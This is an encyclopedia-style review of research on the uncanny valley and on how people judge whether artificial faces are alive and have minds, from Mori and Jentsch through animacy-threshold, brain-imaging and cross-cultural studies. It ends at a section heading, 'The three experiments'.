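# Mind attribution to human-like artificial faces and the uncanny valley

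## The uncanny valley and what it means to see a mind in a face

The uncanny valley is a proposed dip in people's liking for robots, dolls and computer-made figures that look almost, but not quite, human. The Japanese roboticist Masahiro Mori introduced the idea in a 1970 essay, available in an authorised English translation as Mori (2012), *The Uncanny Valley*. His main example is an artificial hand. By 1970, makers of prosthetics could copy wrinkles, veins, fingernails and even fingerprints, and the result could pass for a real hand at a glance. But someone who shakes such a hand believing it is real feels a limp grip and cold skin, has an eerie sensation and loses any sense of affinity with it.

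Researchers call that feeling uncanniness and usually measure it by asking people for ratings. The hand stays the same, and only the onlooker's belief about what it is changes. An android, a robot built to look like a particular or typical human being, can cause the same change in belief. Because an android has a face, the onlooker may have taken it for something that thinks and feels.

### Mori's curve

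Mori drew the idea as a graph, with likeness to a human on the horizontal axis, from 0 to 100 per cent, and a quantity he named *shinwakan*, which the 2012 translation renders as affinity, on the vertical axis. An industrial robot arm with no face or legs sits near the origin, and a toy robot with a head and limbs sits partway up the first hill. Affinity rises with likeness for a while, then drops sharply below zero, where the prosthetic hand lies, and climbs again towards the healthy human at the far end.

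Mori thought that movement raises the peaks and deepens the valley. People feel a little more affinity for a factory robot that moves its gripper like a hand, but a prosthetic hand becomes eerier when it starts to move. At the 1970 World Exposition in Osaka, one robot had 29 pairs of artificial muscles in its face and could smile, but at half speed the smile turned creepy. For things that do not move, Mori put a corpse at the bottom of the valley, and described death as a fall into it from the second peak. Mori guessed that the eerie feeling comes from an instinct for self-preservation, but admitted to not having thought about it deeply. Mori advised designers to stop at the first peak and build machines that are moderately human-like and well liked.

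Mori based none of this on measurement. Robertson (2020), in *No Place for Robots*, went back to the Japanese text and found that the axes have no fixed intervals. The simpler of Mori's graphs shows only a toy robot and a bunraku puppet (from traditional Japanese puppet theatre) on either side of an empty valley; the English version adds other objects, including the hand. Mori told the journalist Norri Kageki, in *An Uncanny Mind* (2012), that the valley was more "a piece of advice" for robot designers than a scientific statement.

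Robertson also objects that Mori left out time, and this matters more than the details of the drawing. In the story of the hand, somebody takes it for real and then finds out that it isn't. The graph can't show this sequence because it gives each object one position, as if a hand had a fixed degree of likeness and a fixed effect on everyone who encounters it.

The meaning of the vertical axis is also unclear. Mori coined the word *shinwakan* for it, which was first translated into English as "familiarity" in a 1978 book by the critic Jasia Reichardt. Diel, Weigelt and MacDorman (2022), in *A meta-analysis of the uncanny valley's independent and dependent variables*, explain why this translation leads to a contradiction. Psychologists usually treat familiarity as the opposite of novelty, so something with zero familiarity is completely new, and the bottom of the valley, which lies below zero,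 would have to be even newer. Other researchers have used likability, warmth, comfort, or eeriness with the scale reversed. These measures are not equivalent, since a robot can be unlikable without being eerie.

Karl MacDorman, who translated the essay with Kageki, goes further. In Live Science's *Robotics' Uncanny Valley Gets New Translation*, he describes *shinwakan* as the feeling of being in the presence of another human being, a "meeting of minds", and the uncanny as the moment when that sense of synchrony breaks down. If he is right, the valley was about minds from the start, and the unease comes from discovering that there is no mind there. But this is a hypothesis about the cause of the feeling, and a translator's interpretation cannot establish it. Likability ratings of photographs cannot establish it either, because they don't measure whether people felt a meeting of minds fail.

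### Jentsch and the doubt about life

The German psychiatrist Ernst Jentsch published a related idea 64 years before Mori, who cites neither Jentsch nor Sigmund Freud, whose later essay on the uncanny discusses Jentsch's. In *On the Psychology of the Uncanny*, Jentsch (1906) traced the feeling to uncertainty. He considered doubt about whether an apparently living being is animate, or whether a lifeless object might be, especially powerful. This doubt has the most effect while the person is barely aware of it, and once it is settled, another feeling usually takes over. In Jentsch's example, a traveller sits down on a tree trunk in a forest and feels it move. The traveller is terrified until the trunk proves to be a giant snake, and then the terror gives way to ordinary concern for safety.

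Jentsch conceded that a life-size wax figure can remain unpleasant to sensitive people even after they have decided that it is not alive, which a theory based on doubt does not predict. He suggested that half-conscious doubts might return whenever the viewer looks back and notices finer details, or that the memory of the first awkward impression might linger.

Jentsch also observed that life-size automata that dance or blow trumpets disturb people more when their mechanism is finer and their form more lifelike, while a small doll that opens and closes its eyes bothers hardly anyone. In his view, a person can also seem like a machine, and an epileptic fit unsettles untrained onlookers because they suddenly see mechanical processes at work in what they had taken for a unified mind.

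### Life, mind and human qualities

Jentsch did not clearly distinguish being alive from having a mind, but the two need separate terms. Animacy is how alive a face or figure looks to an observer. Mind attribution is the judgement that something has mental capacities, whether or not it has them. A frog is clearly alive, but people disagree about how much goes on in its mind.

The usual vocabulary for what people attribute comes from an online survey by Gray, Gray and Wegner (2007), reported in *Dimensions of Mind Perception*. Respondents compared 13 characters, including a frog, a family dog, a five-month-old baby, an adult man and woman, a man in a persistent vegetative state, a dead woman, God, and Kismet, a robot that responds to people with gaze, facial expressions and babble. In each survey, they compared the characters two at a time on a single question, such as which was more capable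 of feeling pain. Eighteen questions concerned mental capacities and six concerned personal judgements, such as which character the respondent liked more. The researchers collected 2,399 completed surveys from 2,040 people.

They then ran a factor analysis, which finds measures that rise and fall together and reduces them to a few underlying dimensions. Two dimensions explained 97% of the variation in the ratings. One, which the researchers called experience, covers hunger, fear, pain, pleasure and seven other capacities, most of them feelings. The other, agency, covers self-control, morality, memory, planning and three more. Normal adults were rated highest on both and the dead woman was seen as having neither, according to Harvard Gazette's *What does it mean to have a mind* (2007). God was seen as having much agency and little experience. The man in the vegetative state was rated low on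 agency and near the middle on experience.

The distinction also matters for moral judgments. When respondents chose which character more deserved punishment for causing a death, their answers correlated more strongly with agency (0.82) than with experience (0.22). When they chose which one it would be more painful to harm, their answers correlated more strongly with experience (0.85) than with agency (0.26).

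Gray and colleagues attribute 88% of the variance to experience and 8% to agency, which makes agency look minor. Those shares match the factors before rotation, the step in which the analyst turns the axes so that each capacity lines up with one of them as far as possible. The loadings in the *Supporting Online Material for Dimensions of Mind Perception* (2007), which measure how strongly each capacity is tied to each dimension, imply that after rotation the two dimensions account for about 48% each. Several capacities, however, load about equally on both. Consciousness loads 0.71 on experience and 0.69 on agency, and personality and pride are similar. Weisman, Dweck and Markman (2017), in *Rethinking people's conceptions of mental life*, think it premature to conclude that people divide mental life into these two parts, since the framework may capture only how they tell one kind of being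 from another. That objection matters less here, because someone looking at an android is trying to tell what kind of being it is.

The survey asked respondents what each character is capable of feeling, not what it was feeling at the time. Someone who wonders whether a stranger is angry or just tired already assumes that the stranger has a mind, whereas someone looking at an android may doubt that it has one. The dispute over the uncanny valley is about this more basic judgement of whether a thing has a mind at all, which is separate from the skill of reading a face's mood correctly.

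Anthropomorphism means attributing human characteristics to something that is not human. Jentsch gave the example of small children, who talk seriously to a chair or a spoon and hit lifeless things to punish them. Dehumanisation means perceiving a person, or a thing first taken for a person, as lacking human qualities. Mori's handshake could be a case of anthropomorphism followed within a second or two by dehumanisation, but this is disputed.

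### Whether the valley exists

Mori's curve is hard to test. Many researchers have used a small or arbitrary set of figures that may not cover the whole range of human likeness. Others have blended pictures of a robot's face and a human one into morphs, but a badly aligned morph can end up with something like two noses, which puts people off regardless of how human the face looks.

Mathur and Reichling avoided both problems in *Navigating a social world with robot partners* (2016). They gathered pictures of 80 existing robots' faces. A conference abstract of the same title (Mathur, 2017) describes this sample as objectively chosen. Participants rated how mechanical or human each face looked, from −100 to 100, and how likable it was, on a scale of the same length. The ratings traced a valley when plotted against each other. The researchers found a similar valley with series of digitally composed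 faces, and they saw signs that the valley may subtly affect how much people trust a robot.

Later work has mostly supported this. Yamaguchi (2025), in *Item-level implicit affective measures reveal the uncanny valley of robot faces*, had 207 people rate an enlarged set of the same faces and found the valley again. It also appeared in two tasks in which participants gave no opinion of the faces. In one, a robot's face flashes up just before a word, and the experimenter measures how quickly and accurately the participant classes the word as positive or negative. Yamaguchi notes, however, that an earlier team found no valley among older adults. The rating question also asked how pleasant or creepy it would be to deal with the robot at, for example, a museum information desk. This mixes liking and eeriness in one scale, so the ratings cannot show which of them dips.

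Two teams have pooled the wider literature, and their results appear to conflict. Diel and colleagues took 247 effect sizes from 72 of the 468 studies they started with. The average effect was a Hedges' g of 1.01 (interval 0.80 to 1.22), which means a gap of about one standard deviation between two averages and is large for psychology. The effect varied with how researchers made their pictures. It was 1.46 for distorted faces (with a very wide interval, 0.69 to 2.24), 1.20 for collections of distinct robots, characters and people, 0.99 for figures rendered at different levels of realism, and 0.94 for morphs.

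Diel and colleagues list seven ways researchers have understood the effect, including a curve like Mori's, a mismatch between human and nonhuman features, and difficulty in telling a human from a robot. A large g is good evidence that certain near-human or distorted figures repel people, but it is little evidence of how affinity changes across the whole range from a factory arm to a living person. Some of the experiments they cite found that affinity rose steadily with human likeness, or that people reacted no differently to androids than to humans.

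Mara, Appel and Gnambs (2022), in *Human-Like Robots and the Uncanny Valley*, tested the shape of the curve by combining 49 studies, with 3,556 participants and 131 evaluations of robots, that all used the same questionnaire to measure human likeness and likeability. They included real robots and photographs or videos of them, but excluded avatars and morphs. Liking rose with human likeness and then levelled off at about 75% of the likeness scale, with no dip. People rated moving robots as more human-like than still ones, but movement didn't change how much people liked them or the shape of the curve, contrary to Mori's prediction. This test of movement was weak because only 19 of the results came from still robots.

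The missing dip is weak evidence against the valley, because hardly any of the robots looked human enough for a dip to be expected. A third of the ratings were of NAO, a small plastic humanoid that is clearly a robot. Almost no average scores for human likeness exceeded 3.5 out of 5. Mara and colleagues therefore conclude that they can neither confirm nor reject Mori's claim about androids. The studies were also small, with a median of 21 participants per sample.

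The two meta-analyses are compatible if we distinguish Mori's curve from the uncanny feeling. The curve is a claim about all degrees of human likeness, and its best support comes from the 80 robot faces and the studies that reused them. The uncanny feeling is a reaction to some replicas. It can be strong and common even if the curve is wrong, so it needs a causal explanation either way.

Several of the proposed causes involve expectations about minds or humans. Viewers may be disturbed to see feelings in a machine, they may attribute humanity to the figure and then withdraw it, or their brains may predict a human being and perceive something else. Rival explanations don't depend on mind attribution. They attribute the unease to clashing features, difficulty categorizing the figure, or an evolved aversion to disease. Researchers still need to determine whether the unease comes from attributing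 a mind to the figure, from withdrawing that attribution, or from neither.

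## How people decide that a face is alive

People can stop attributing a mind to an android only if they first attributed one to it. Any theory that ties uncanniness to minds therefore depends on a more ordinary judgement, that a face belongs to a living person. Much of what psychologists know about this judgement comes from Thalia Wheatley and Christine Looser, who studied it together at Dartmouth College. They think it has two steps. A quick, lenient process picks out anything arranged like a face, and then a slower, stricter one checks whether the face is alive.

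### Why a face detector should make mistakes

People see faces in clouds, house fronts and the grilles of cars. Wheatley, Weinberg and colleagues (2011), in *Mind Perception*, argue that a useful face detector ought to make errors like these, comparing it to a smoke alarm. Manufacturers make smoke alarms sensitive enough to go off now and then when nothing is burning, because a less sensitive alarm would be slower and would sometimes miss a real fire.

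The reasoning comes from signal detection theory, a mathematical treatment of decisions under uncertainty. It separates an observer's sensitivity (how well they can tell a face from something else) from their criterion (how much evidence they need before they answer "face"). An observer with a lenient criterion misses fewer faces but raises more false alarms than an equally sensitive observer with a strict one.

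Which criterion is best depends on what the errors cost. Call the probability that a pattern is a real face p, the cost of missing a real face M, and the cost of a false alarm F. Ignoring the pattern then costs p × M on average, and reacting to it costs (1 − p) × F. Reacting is cheaper whenever

p > F / (F + M)

If missing a face is as bad as seeing one that isn't there, it makes sense to react only when a face is more likely than not. But if overlooking a person, who might be a friend or an enemy, is 99 times as bad as looking twice at a cloud, it makes sense to react to anything with more than a 1% chance of being a face, even though many of those reactions will be false alarms.

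False alarms in face detection do little harm only if people soon dismiss them. Somebody who never did would treat cars and houses as if they had minds. Because adults don't normally wonder what a doll is thinking, Wheatley and colleagues infer that people make a further check after detecting a face. By then the viewer is already looking at the face, and the risk is now of wasting attention and sympathy on an object.

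This argument is about what would be useful, and it can also justify a lenient standard for judging something alive, since mistaking a rock for a bear is safer than the reverse. Only experiments can show how strict people actually are.

### Where life appears between a doll and a person

Film studios spent millions on lifelike computer-made characters for *The Polar Express* and *Beowulf*, but reviewers complained that the characters lacked humanity. In *The Tipping Point of Animacy*, Looser and Wheatley (2010) asked how human a face has to look before people accept it as alive. They paired pictures of 20 lifeless faces, such as dolls and statues, with photographs of similar-looking people. Software then blended each pair in equal steps to make 20 morph continua, each running from a lifeless face to a human one.

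Sixty students rated 220 of these pictures, 11 from each continuum at intervals of 10 percentage points. The scale had seven points, from "definitely alive" to "definitely not alive", and each picture stayed on the screen until the student answered. Looser and Wheatley rescaled the answers to run from 0 (not alive) to 1 (alive), so that the middle answer became 0.5. Then they fitted an S-shaped curve, the cumulative normal function, to each student's ratings:

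animacy(x) = Φ((x − μ) / σ)

Here x is the human share of the picture, μ is the value of x at the middle of the S, and σ sets how gradually the curve rises. When x equals μ, the expression in the outer brackets is zero, and Φ(0) is 0.5. So μ is the point of subjective equality, where a face is as likely to look alive as not. On a graph, it is the value of x where the curve crosses 0.5.

The equality point averaged 64% human, with a standard deviation of 7 points between students, so a picture that was half person and half doll still looked more like a doll. If people simply reported how much of the picture was human, the equality point would be 50%.

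The students also scrolled through each continuum in steps of 2 points and picked the first picture on the living side of the boundary. Looser and Wheatley call this the just-noticeable point, and it averaged 67%. The two methods agree closely, so the size of the steps can't have created the boundary.

But the figure does depend on the dolls. Another 46 people rated how realistic the 20 lifeless faces were, and the less realistic the doll, the more human the blend had to be before it looked alive (correlation −0.6). The percentage is a mixing ratio between two particular pictures, not a position on Mori's scale of human likeness.

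#### A boundary people can see

An S-shaped curve might only reflect how people use rating scales, so Looser and Wheatley tested perception more directly. They showed 25 new participants two pictures for half a second each, a quarter of a second apart, and asked whether the pictures were the same or different. When the pictures differed, they were always 18 percentage points apart on the same continuum, so the physical difference stayed the same size and only its position varied.

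The measure of sensitivity was d′ (d-prime), from signal detection theory. It is zero for somebody who can't tell the two cases apart, and it doesn't rise just because they tend to answer "different". Sensitivity was highest, at 0.78, for pairs that straddled the equality point. It was 0.43 for pairs at the human end and 0.27 at the doll end.

Blends near the middle of a continuum are more visually distorted than those near the ends, and this alone might make them easier to tell apart. To control for this, Looser and Wheatley tested pairs around the mirror image of the equality point, at roughly 36% human, where the blending is just as heavy but the face looks lifeless. Sensitivity to the differences within these pairs was only 0.46.

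Psychologists call this pattern categorical perception. The classic example is the rainbow, where wavelength changes smoothly but people see bands of colour. Looser and Wheatley conclude that a wax figure may be far more realistic than a cheap doll and still count as equally lifeless, because life, unlike realism, doesn't come in degrees. That goes a little beyond the data, since their students' ratings rose somewhat from dolls to blends. The boundary is a steep part of the curve, and even there people often failed to notice the change (d′ = 0.78).

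#### Mind, pain and plans

Two months later 29 of the students came back, and 25 did the task correctly. They rated the same 220 pictures on whether the face could formulate a plan, could feel pain and had a mind. The questions about plans and pain correspond to Gray and colleagues' agency and experience. The question about mind always came last, so that students could not base their other answers on it.

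The curves for planning, pain and mind nearly matched the curve for being alive. Ratings for planning correlated with the earlier animacy ratings at 0.96, those for pain at 0.95 and those for mind at 0.92, and the four points of subjective equality did not differ reliably. People credited a face with a mind, and with the ability to feel and plan, at about the point where it began to look alive.

This result is weaker evidence than it seems that life and mind are a single judgement. The pictures varied only from doll to human, and for any given picture, the sensible answer to every question was the same. The set included nothing alive but simple-minded, like a frog, or clever but lifeless, like a computer, and such cases are needed to separate the two judgements.

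#### Pleasantness and the eyes

The students also rated how pleasant the faces were. Their ratings rose almost in a straight line (r² = 0.96), from 2.14 out of 7 for the pure dolls to 3.88 for the pictures that were 90% human. They did not drop somewhere near the boundary, as they should have if there were an uncanny valley in these continua.

Some participants remarked that certain blends were creepy. Looser and Wheatley point out that they had not designed the experiment to test such reactions, and a pleasantness scale measures eeriness poorly. Still, doubt about whether a face is alive should be greatest at the equality point, and participants did not find the faces there less pleasant. This counts against the simplest version of Jentsch's theory.

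In a third experiment, 27 students saw only part of each face through an oval opening: an eye, the mouth, the nose or a patch of skin. Ratings of the eye alone accounted for 75% of the variation in ratings of the whole face. The mouth added another 5%, and the nose and skin did not reliably add more. Every opening was sized to fit the mouth, so the pictures of the eye probably also showed some of the skin and muscle around it.

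Even an eye cut from an unaltered photograph of a person did not look fully alive. No single feature scored above 0.68 on the scale from 0 to 1, and noses and skin never passed 0.5. Looser and Wheatley suggest that the impression of life may need the whole face, and propose turning faces upside down to test this.

### The two steps in the brain

The ratings show which faces people judge to be alive, but not when they make that judgment. To measure the timing, Wheatley and colleagues recorded event-related potentials, the brain's average electrical responses to a stimulus, from 19 students at Stony Brook University. The students' only task was to look at pictures of 20 human faces, 20 dolls' faces and 20 clocks. Each picture appeared twice, for one second each time.

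The early brain response to faces has two names, depending on which electrodes serve as the reference. At the back of the head it is the N170, a negative wave about 170 milliseconds after a picture appears, and at the top of the head it is the vertex positive potential. Both are larger for faces than for other objects. In this study, the signal at the top of the head between 175 and 200 milliseconds was 3.8 microvolts more positive for human faces, and 3.7 microvolts more positive for dolls, than for clocks. The N170 gave the same result.

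From 400 milliseconds until the picture disappeared, human faces evoked a signal over the front of the head 2.3 microvolts more positive than dolls did. The responses to dolls and clocks did not differ reliably in this period, although the early response to dolls had resembled the response to human faces.

Other work suggests that the early response is lenient. Itier, Van Roon and Alain, in *Species sensitivity of early face and eye processing*, found larger responses to human, ape, cat and dog faces, and to isolated eyes, than to houses.

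Wheatley and colleagues caution that the late positivity may not reflect the perception of minds. Human faces may be more interesting, familiar or memorable than dolls, in which case the signal would reflect general attention. The students may also have found their own ways to pass the time and treated the categories differently. Even if the signal does reflect the difference between people and dolls, it could track life rather than mind. Wheatley and colleagues suggest comparing human hands with dolls' hands. If the same difference appeared there, animacy would be the better description.

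The researchers averaged the signal over a period starting at 400 milliseconds, but the curves had begun to separate before then, soon after the early response, so 400 milliseconds should not be read as the moment the brain decides that a face is alive. They found no difference at 175 to 200 milliseconds, but with 19 viewers they can't rule out a small one.

Benjamin Balas and Kami Koldewyn found in *Early visual ERP sensitivity to the species and animacy of faces* (2013) that real and artificial faces already evoke different brain responses at about 100 milliseconds, before the N170. This fits poorly with a strict sequence in which the brain first detects a face and then examines it for life.

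The early effect need not mean that people recognise life within a tenth of a second. The response at 100 milliseconds is very sensitive to simple properties of an image, and it is larger for faces than for cars even when researchers scramble the pictures into meaningless texture. Plastic and skin reflect light differently, so a difference in texture or contrast could produce the early effect without any judgement about the face. Wheatley and colleagues matched the brightness of their pictures, which removes one such cue but not the others.

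#### Form and life pulled apart

A doll and a person differ in more than whether they are alive, so comparing them can't show which difference matters. Looser, Guntupalli and Wheatley (2012), in *Multivoxel Patterns in Face-Sensitive Temporal Regions Reveal an Encoding Schema*, used functional magnetic resonance imaging, which measures changes in blood oxygen in the brain, while people looked at humans, mannequins, real dogs and toy dogs. Including dogs let them vary the shape of the face separately from whether it was alive.

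For each brain region, the researchers tested which kinds of face evoked similar patterns of activity. If a region responds only to a face's form, people and mannequins should evoke similar patterns, and so should real dogs and toy dogs. If it also responds to whether the face is alive, the patterns for people and real dogs should have something in common.

Responses in the inferior occipital gyrus, an early stage of face processing at the back of the brain, were organised by form alone. Responses in two later regions, the lateral fusiform gyrus and the right superior temporal sulcus, also differed between living and lifeless faces. Human faces stood out most from all the others in the fusiform region.

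The order fits the two-step idea, but the experiment could not time it because blood flow changes over seconds. Looser and colleagues instead inferred the order from other research on where these regions sit in the chain of processing. Results of this kind can also be interpreted differently. *Untangling the Animacy Organization of Occipitotemporal Cortex* (2021) tested why parts of the visual cortex seem to rank animals by how animate they are, and found that the ranking came from how much each animal's face and body resemble a human's. The study concerned animals, not dolls, but it suggests that brain activity that seems to encode life may instead encode human likeness.

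### The threshold moves with the face and the viewer

People don't all draw the line between lifeless and alive in the same place for every face, so the judgment seems to depend on more than the image. Some of the reported shifts are better established than others.

#### Expression and sex

Bowling and Banissy (2017), in *Emotion expression modulates perception of animacy from faces*, repeated the procedure online with 104 people and 19 new doll-to-human continua. The average threshold was 69%, close to Looser and Wheatley's 67%, and was about the same for colour and black-and-white pictures.

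Happy faces looked alive at a lower threshold than neutral ones. The drop was clear for men's faces (68% to 64%) but too small to be reliable for women's (71% to 70%). Men's faces also had lower thresholds than women's, as Balas had found. Balas had suggested that viewers treat women's faces more like objects, but participants' scores on Bowling and Banissy's questionnaire about objectifying women did not predict their thresholds.

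The researchers then replaced the dolls with computer-made versions of the same people. The threshold dropped to 59% and no longer depended on expression or sex. The computer-made faces looked so much like the photographs that ratings hardly changed from one end of a continuum to the other, and the researchers could not calculate equality points. Happy faces still received higher ratings for being alive and having a mind. A threshold measured with dolls therefore doesn't apply to more realistic artificial faces.

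Ratings of the ability to feel pain also followed a different pattern from the others. In both experiments, people rated neutral faces as more able to feel pain than happy ones, but happy faces as more alive. In the second, they also rated women's faces as more able to feel pain than men's, but men's faces as more alive. Some participants may have judged whether the face looked in pain, or relied on stereotypes about women's sensitivity to pain. Even so, judgements of life and of pain don't always move together, although Looser and Wheatley's nearly identical curves had suggested that they do.

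#### Group and culture

Hackel, Looser and Van Bavel (2014) told American participants that the blended faces belonged to members of their own group or another. Some groups were arbitrary, and others were universities or political parties. According to the summary in *Real or Artificial?* (Krumhuber, Swiderska and colleagues, 2015), people applied a stricter threshold for seeing a mind in an outsider, especially if they identified strongly with their own group. The group labels produced this effect, so unfamiliar facial features can't explain it.

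However, when Democrats and Republicans felt threatened by the other party, they saw minds in its members more readily. The blog post *Group membership shapes mind perception*, from the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, describes this as a possible reversal of ordinary dehumanisation. The finding also fits the smoke alarm analogy, since failing to notice a mind is a more dangerous error when the mind may be hostile.

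Krumhuber and colleagues compared judgments across cultures. Instead of dolls, they used photographs of ten white men. A graphic artist altered the skin texture but not the shape of each face, and software blended each altered picture with its original. In the first experiment, 33 white British students and 44 South Asian students in India rated these faces. In the second, 66 other Indian students rated either the white faces or a matching set of South Asian ones. The table gives the average equality points, converted from the researchers' picture numbers to the percentage of the human photograph in the blend.

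| Judgement | British students, white faces | Indian students, white faces (first experiment) | Indian students, white faces (second experiment) | Indian students, South Asian faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alive | 60% | 63% | 69% | 56% |
| Feels pain | 61% | 66% | 70% | 56% |
| Can plan | 58% | 71% | 68% | 54% |
| Has a mind | 58% | 63% | 69% | 50% |

Indian students required white faces to look more human than South Asian ones before judging that they were alive or had a mind, and in the second experiment this difference was reliable on all four questions. The comparison between countries is weaker, because only the difference for planning was statistically reliable and students in the two countries may use the rating scale differently.

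Krumhuber and colleagues read the results as subtle dehumanisation of outsiders. But the Indian students also gave the most artificial white faces higher ratings for feeling pain than the most artificial South Asian ones, and their curve for white faces was flatter. People who have seen fewer white faces may be worse at telling a real one from a retouched one, which would flatten the curve even if they were no more reluctant to see a mind in white faces. The degrees of freedom also imply that the comparison of equality points included only about 45 of the 66 students.

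Empathy seemed to matter too. In the first experiment, Indian students who scored low on a questionnaire about empathy for other ethnic groups had a threshold of about 79% for judging white faces to be alive, compared with 53% for those who scored high. The effect did not appear in any of the other judgements.

Bowling and Banissy found contrary evidence. All the faces they showed were white, yet 43 Asian and 48 white participants placed the threshold in the same region. Many of the volunteers came through a London university's participant pool, so they may have been used to seeing white faces, which again suggests that familiarity explains part of the effect. The effect of arbitrary labels in the American study is the best evidence that group membership also matters by itself.

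#### Loneliness

People who want company may be quicker to decide that a face is alive. Powers and colleagues (2014), in *Social connection modulates perceptions of animacy*, reported lower thresholds for seeing a face as alive in people with a stronger need to belong and in people whom the experimenters had made to feel socially disconnected. They suggest that seeing life too readily helps people avoid overlooking possible companions. Bowling and Banissy found no link with the need to belong (a correlation of −0.04 among about 100 people) or with loneliness. They did not test the effect of making people feel disconnected.

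#### Dogs and people

Judgments of other species' faces show how much people rely on practice to decide whether a face is alive. Balas and Auen (2019), in *Perceiving Animacy in Own- and Other-Species Faces*, had 17 students judge women's faces blended with dolls' faces, and 18 others judge real dogs' faces blended with those of plush dogs. Each picture appeared upright or upside down for 160, 320 or 640 milliseconds before a patch of visual noise replaced it. The students pressed one key for a real face and another for a doll.

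With human faces, extra viewing time made no reliable difference, but turning the face upside down meant it had to look more human before people judged it alive. With dogs, orientation made no difference, but at shorter exposures the face had to look more real. Balas and Auen attribute this to expertise. People have seen so many upright human faces that 160 milliseconds is enough to judge one, and they have no comparable skill with dogs for inversion to disrupt. Balas and Auen warn that 20% of the way from a doll to a woman may not be equivalent to 20% of the way from a plush toy to a pug.

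The experiment also casts doubt on how strict the check is, because the boundary for upright human faces did not differ reliably from the physical midpoint of the continuum. An earlier study by Balas's group, which showed faces for 200 milliseconds, had the same result. The task may explain the difference from rating studies. On a rating scale, the equality point is the face that receives the middle answer on average, while with two keys it is the face that people sort equally often into each category. Somebody might sort a face as real and still hesitate to call it alive. However, the scrolling task also asks for a category, and it gave thresholds of 67% and 69%, though it used the word "alive" and had no time limit. Results therefore differ on where the boundary lies, but the evidence that it is sharp is stronger.

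### Faces upside down

Looser and Wheatley's suggestion about the whole face led to a debate about configural processing, the perception of a face by the relations among its parts. Turning a face upside down makes this much harder without removing any features. If configural processing helps people see a face as human, an inverted face should look less human.

Hugenberg, Young and colleagues (2016), in *The Face of Humanity*, found in three experiments that people see a face as less human when it is upside down. In the first, participants saw a face and then decided whether a string of letters was a word. Upright faces brought words such as "soul" to mind more readily than inverted ones did, but inversion made no difference for machine-related words such as "computer". In the second, inversion made it harder to classify human faces as human, but not to classify animals as animals. In the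 third, people rated inverted faces lower on humanlike traits.

The same group followed this with more evidence. Young, Tracy and colleagues (2019) tracked participants' mouse movements as they sorted faces into human and non-human, and found that inverted human faces caused confusion between the categories early in the movement. Wilson, Young and colleagues (2018), in *Configural processing and social judgments*, reported that inversion disrupts judgements of trustworthiness and humanness more than judgements of dominance, a trait that animals also have. One of their four studies was a preregistered replication. According to *Trait Anthropomorphism Predicts Ascribing Human Traits*, people who tend to anthropomorphise ascribe human traits to upright chimpanzee faces but not to inverted ones.

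Eggleston, Cook and Over (2023), in *Are Upside-Down Faces Perceived as Less Human?*, disagree about the cause. In four large preregistered experiments, they found that inversion had no special effect on ratings of uniquely human traits. It moved ratings of every kind towards the average, because viewers see inverted faces less well. A face that looks trustworthy when upright looks less so upside down, and on this account an untrustworthy face should look more trustworthy when inverted. Inversion would then appear to make faces less human whenever the upright faces were rated above average.

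This is a strong objection to the evidence from trait ratings, and it might also apply to Wilson and colleagues' result if their upright faces were closer to average on dominance than on the other traits. It applies less directly to the experiments with words and categories, which involve no trait ratings. But people may classify inverted animals without trouble in those experiments only because they have no special skill with upright ones for inversion to disrupt, as Balas and Auen found with dogs.

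Turning faces upside down only slightly changes how people sort real faces from artificial ones, according to Balas and Auen, who cite one of their own papers and *Of Mannequins and Men* (Deska, Almaraz and Hugenberg, 2017). *Of Mannequins and Men* argues that people ascribe minds to faces that both resemble human faces and engage the same kind of processing. Configural processing probably contributes to the impression of life, but people can still tell a doll from a person when both are upside down.

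The shape of the face also plays some part. *Facing humanness* (2017) reports that the ratio of a face's width to its height predicts how much humanity people ascribe to it. The effect did not extend to every measure. In one study, people rated wide and narrow faces as equally evolved, with averages of 74 and 79, which the journal clarified in a correction. All the faces belonged to real people, so the finding concerns how much humanity people see in a face, not whether they judge it to be alive.

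### From dolls to androids

Almost all of this evidence comes from dolls, statues and blended photographs, which differ from androids in important ways. A blend that is 64% human contains most of a real person's photograph, including light reflected from real eyes. An android is a solid object with silicone skin and manufactured eyes, and eyes create most of the impression of life in a photograph. The brain's early response to an android's face may also differ, as Geiger and Balas (2021) found for robots' faces in *Robot faces elicit responses intermediate to human faces and objects*.

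Wheatley and colleagues note that people attribute minds even to simple, faceless geometric shapes that appear to propel themselves and react to one another. An android that blinks and turns its head therefore gives viewers evidence of a mind that a still doll does not, and this evidence may support or contradict what the face suggests. The threshold for a still picture does not show how viewers combine the evidence from face and movement.

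Dolls are also too easy to reject to test the dehumanisation account, which needs a face that people first judge to be alive and then judge to be lifeless. If people saw every face short of the boundary as plainly lifeless, they would never attribute a mind to an android that fell short, so they would have none to take back. Balas and Auen's results offer little sign of such a reversal with dolls, since people drew the line for human faces in about the same place after 160 milliseconds as after 640. Balas and Auen infer that feelings of creepiness probably don't change much during the first moments with a new face. But they did not measure creepiness, and their faces never moved or stayed in view for more than two-thirds of a second.

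## Seeing feelings in a machine as the cause of unease

Someone who mistakes an android's face for a living one may still see a mind in it after learning what it is. Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner argue in *Feeling robots and human zombies* (2012) that human-looking machines are unnerving because they seem able to feel.

### From a human look to a clash of beliefs

The account starts with human facial features, especially the eyes, which lead people to see a machine as able to feel pain or fear. *The eyes are the window to the uncanny valley*, a later paper from Gray's laboratory, identifies the eyes as the link between a robot's appearance and the mind people see in it. This fits Looser and Wheatley's finding that a face's look of life comes mostly from the eyes.

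People also believe that machines cannot feel. Gray and Wegner think this belief is unusually stubborn because people treat the capacity for experience as part of what a thing essentially is. People don't expect an essential quality to change with appearance, so they don't think silicone skin can give a machine feelings. The viewer sees a face that seems to feel but firmly believes that it doesn't. Psychologists have found in other areas that violating a deep-rooted expectation makes people uneasy, and Gray and Wegner think the uncanny feeling is an example.

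Seeing agency in a machine causes no such clash, because people build machines to compute, plan and carry out tasks, as *Uncanny Valley in Conversation?* (2026) points out. In line with this, the surveys summarised in *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025) show that people see some mind in AI systems, but less experience than agency. In one survey, people rated every AI system, including a robot vacuum cleaner, lower on experience than a human fetus but higher on agency.

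If the trouble is a mismatch, it should also run the other way. People expect other people to feel, so a person who seems not to should be uncanny too. Gray and Wegner mention psychopaths, and also philosophical zombies, imaginary beings from the philosophy of mind who behave like ordinary people but have no conscious experience. They don't write a formula, but their idea amounts to this:

unease grows with | experience seen − experience expected |

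The expected amount is close to nothing for a machine and large for a person.

### The three experiments

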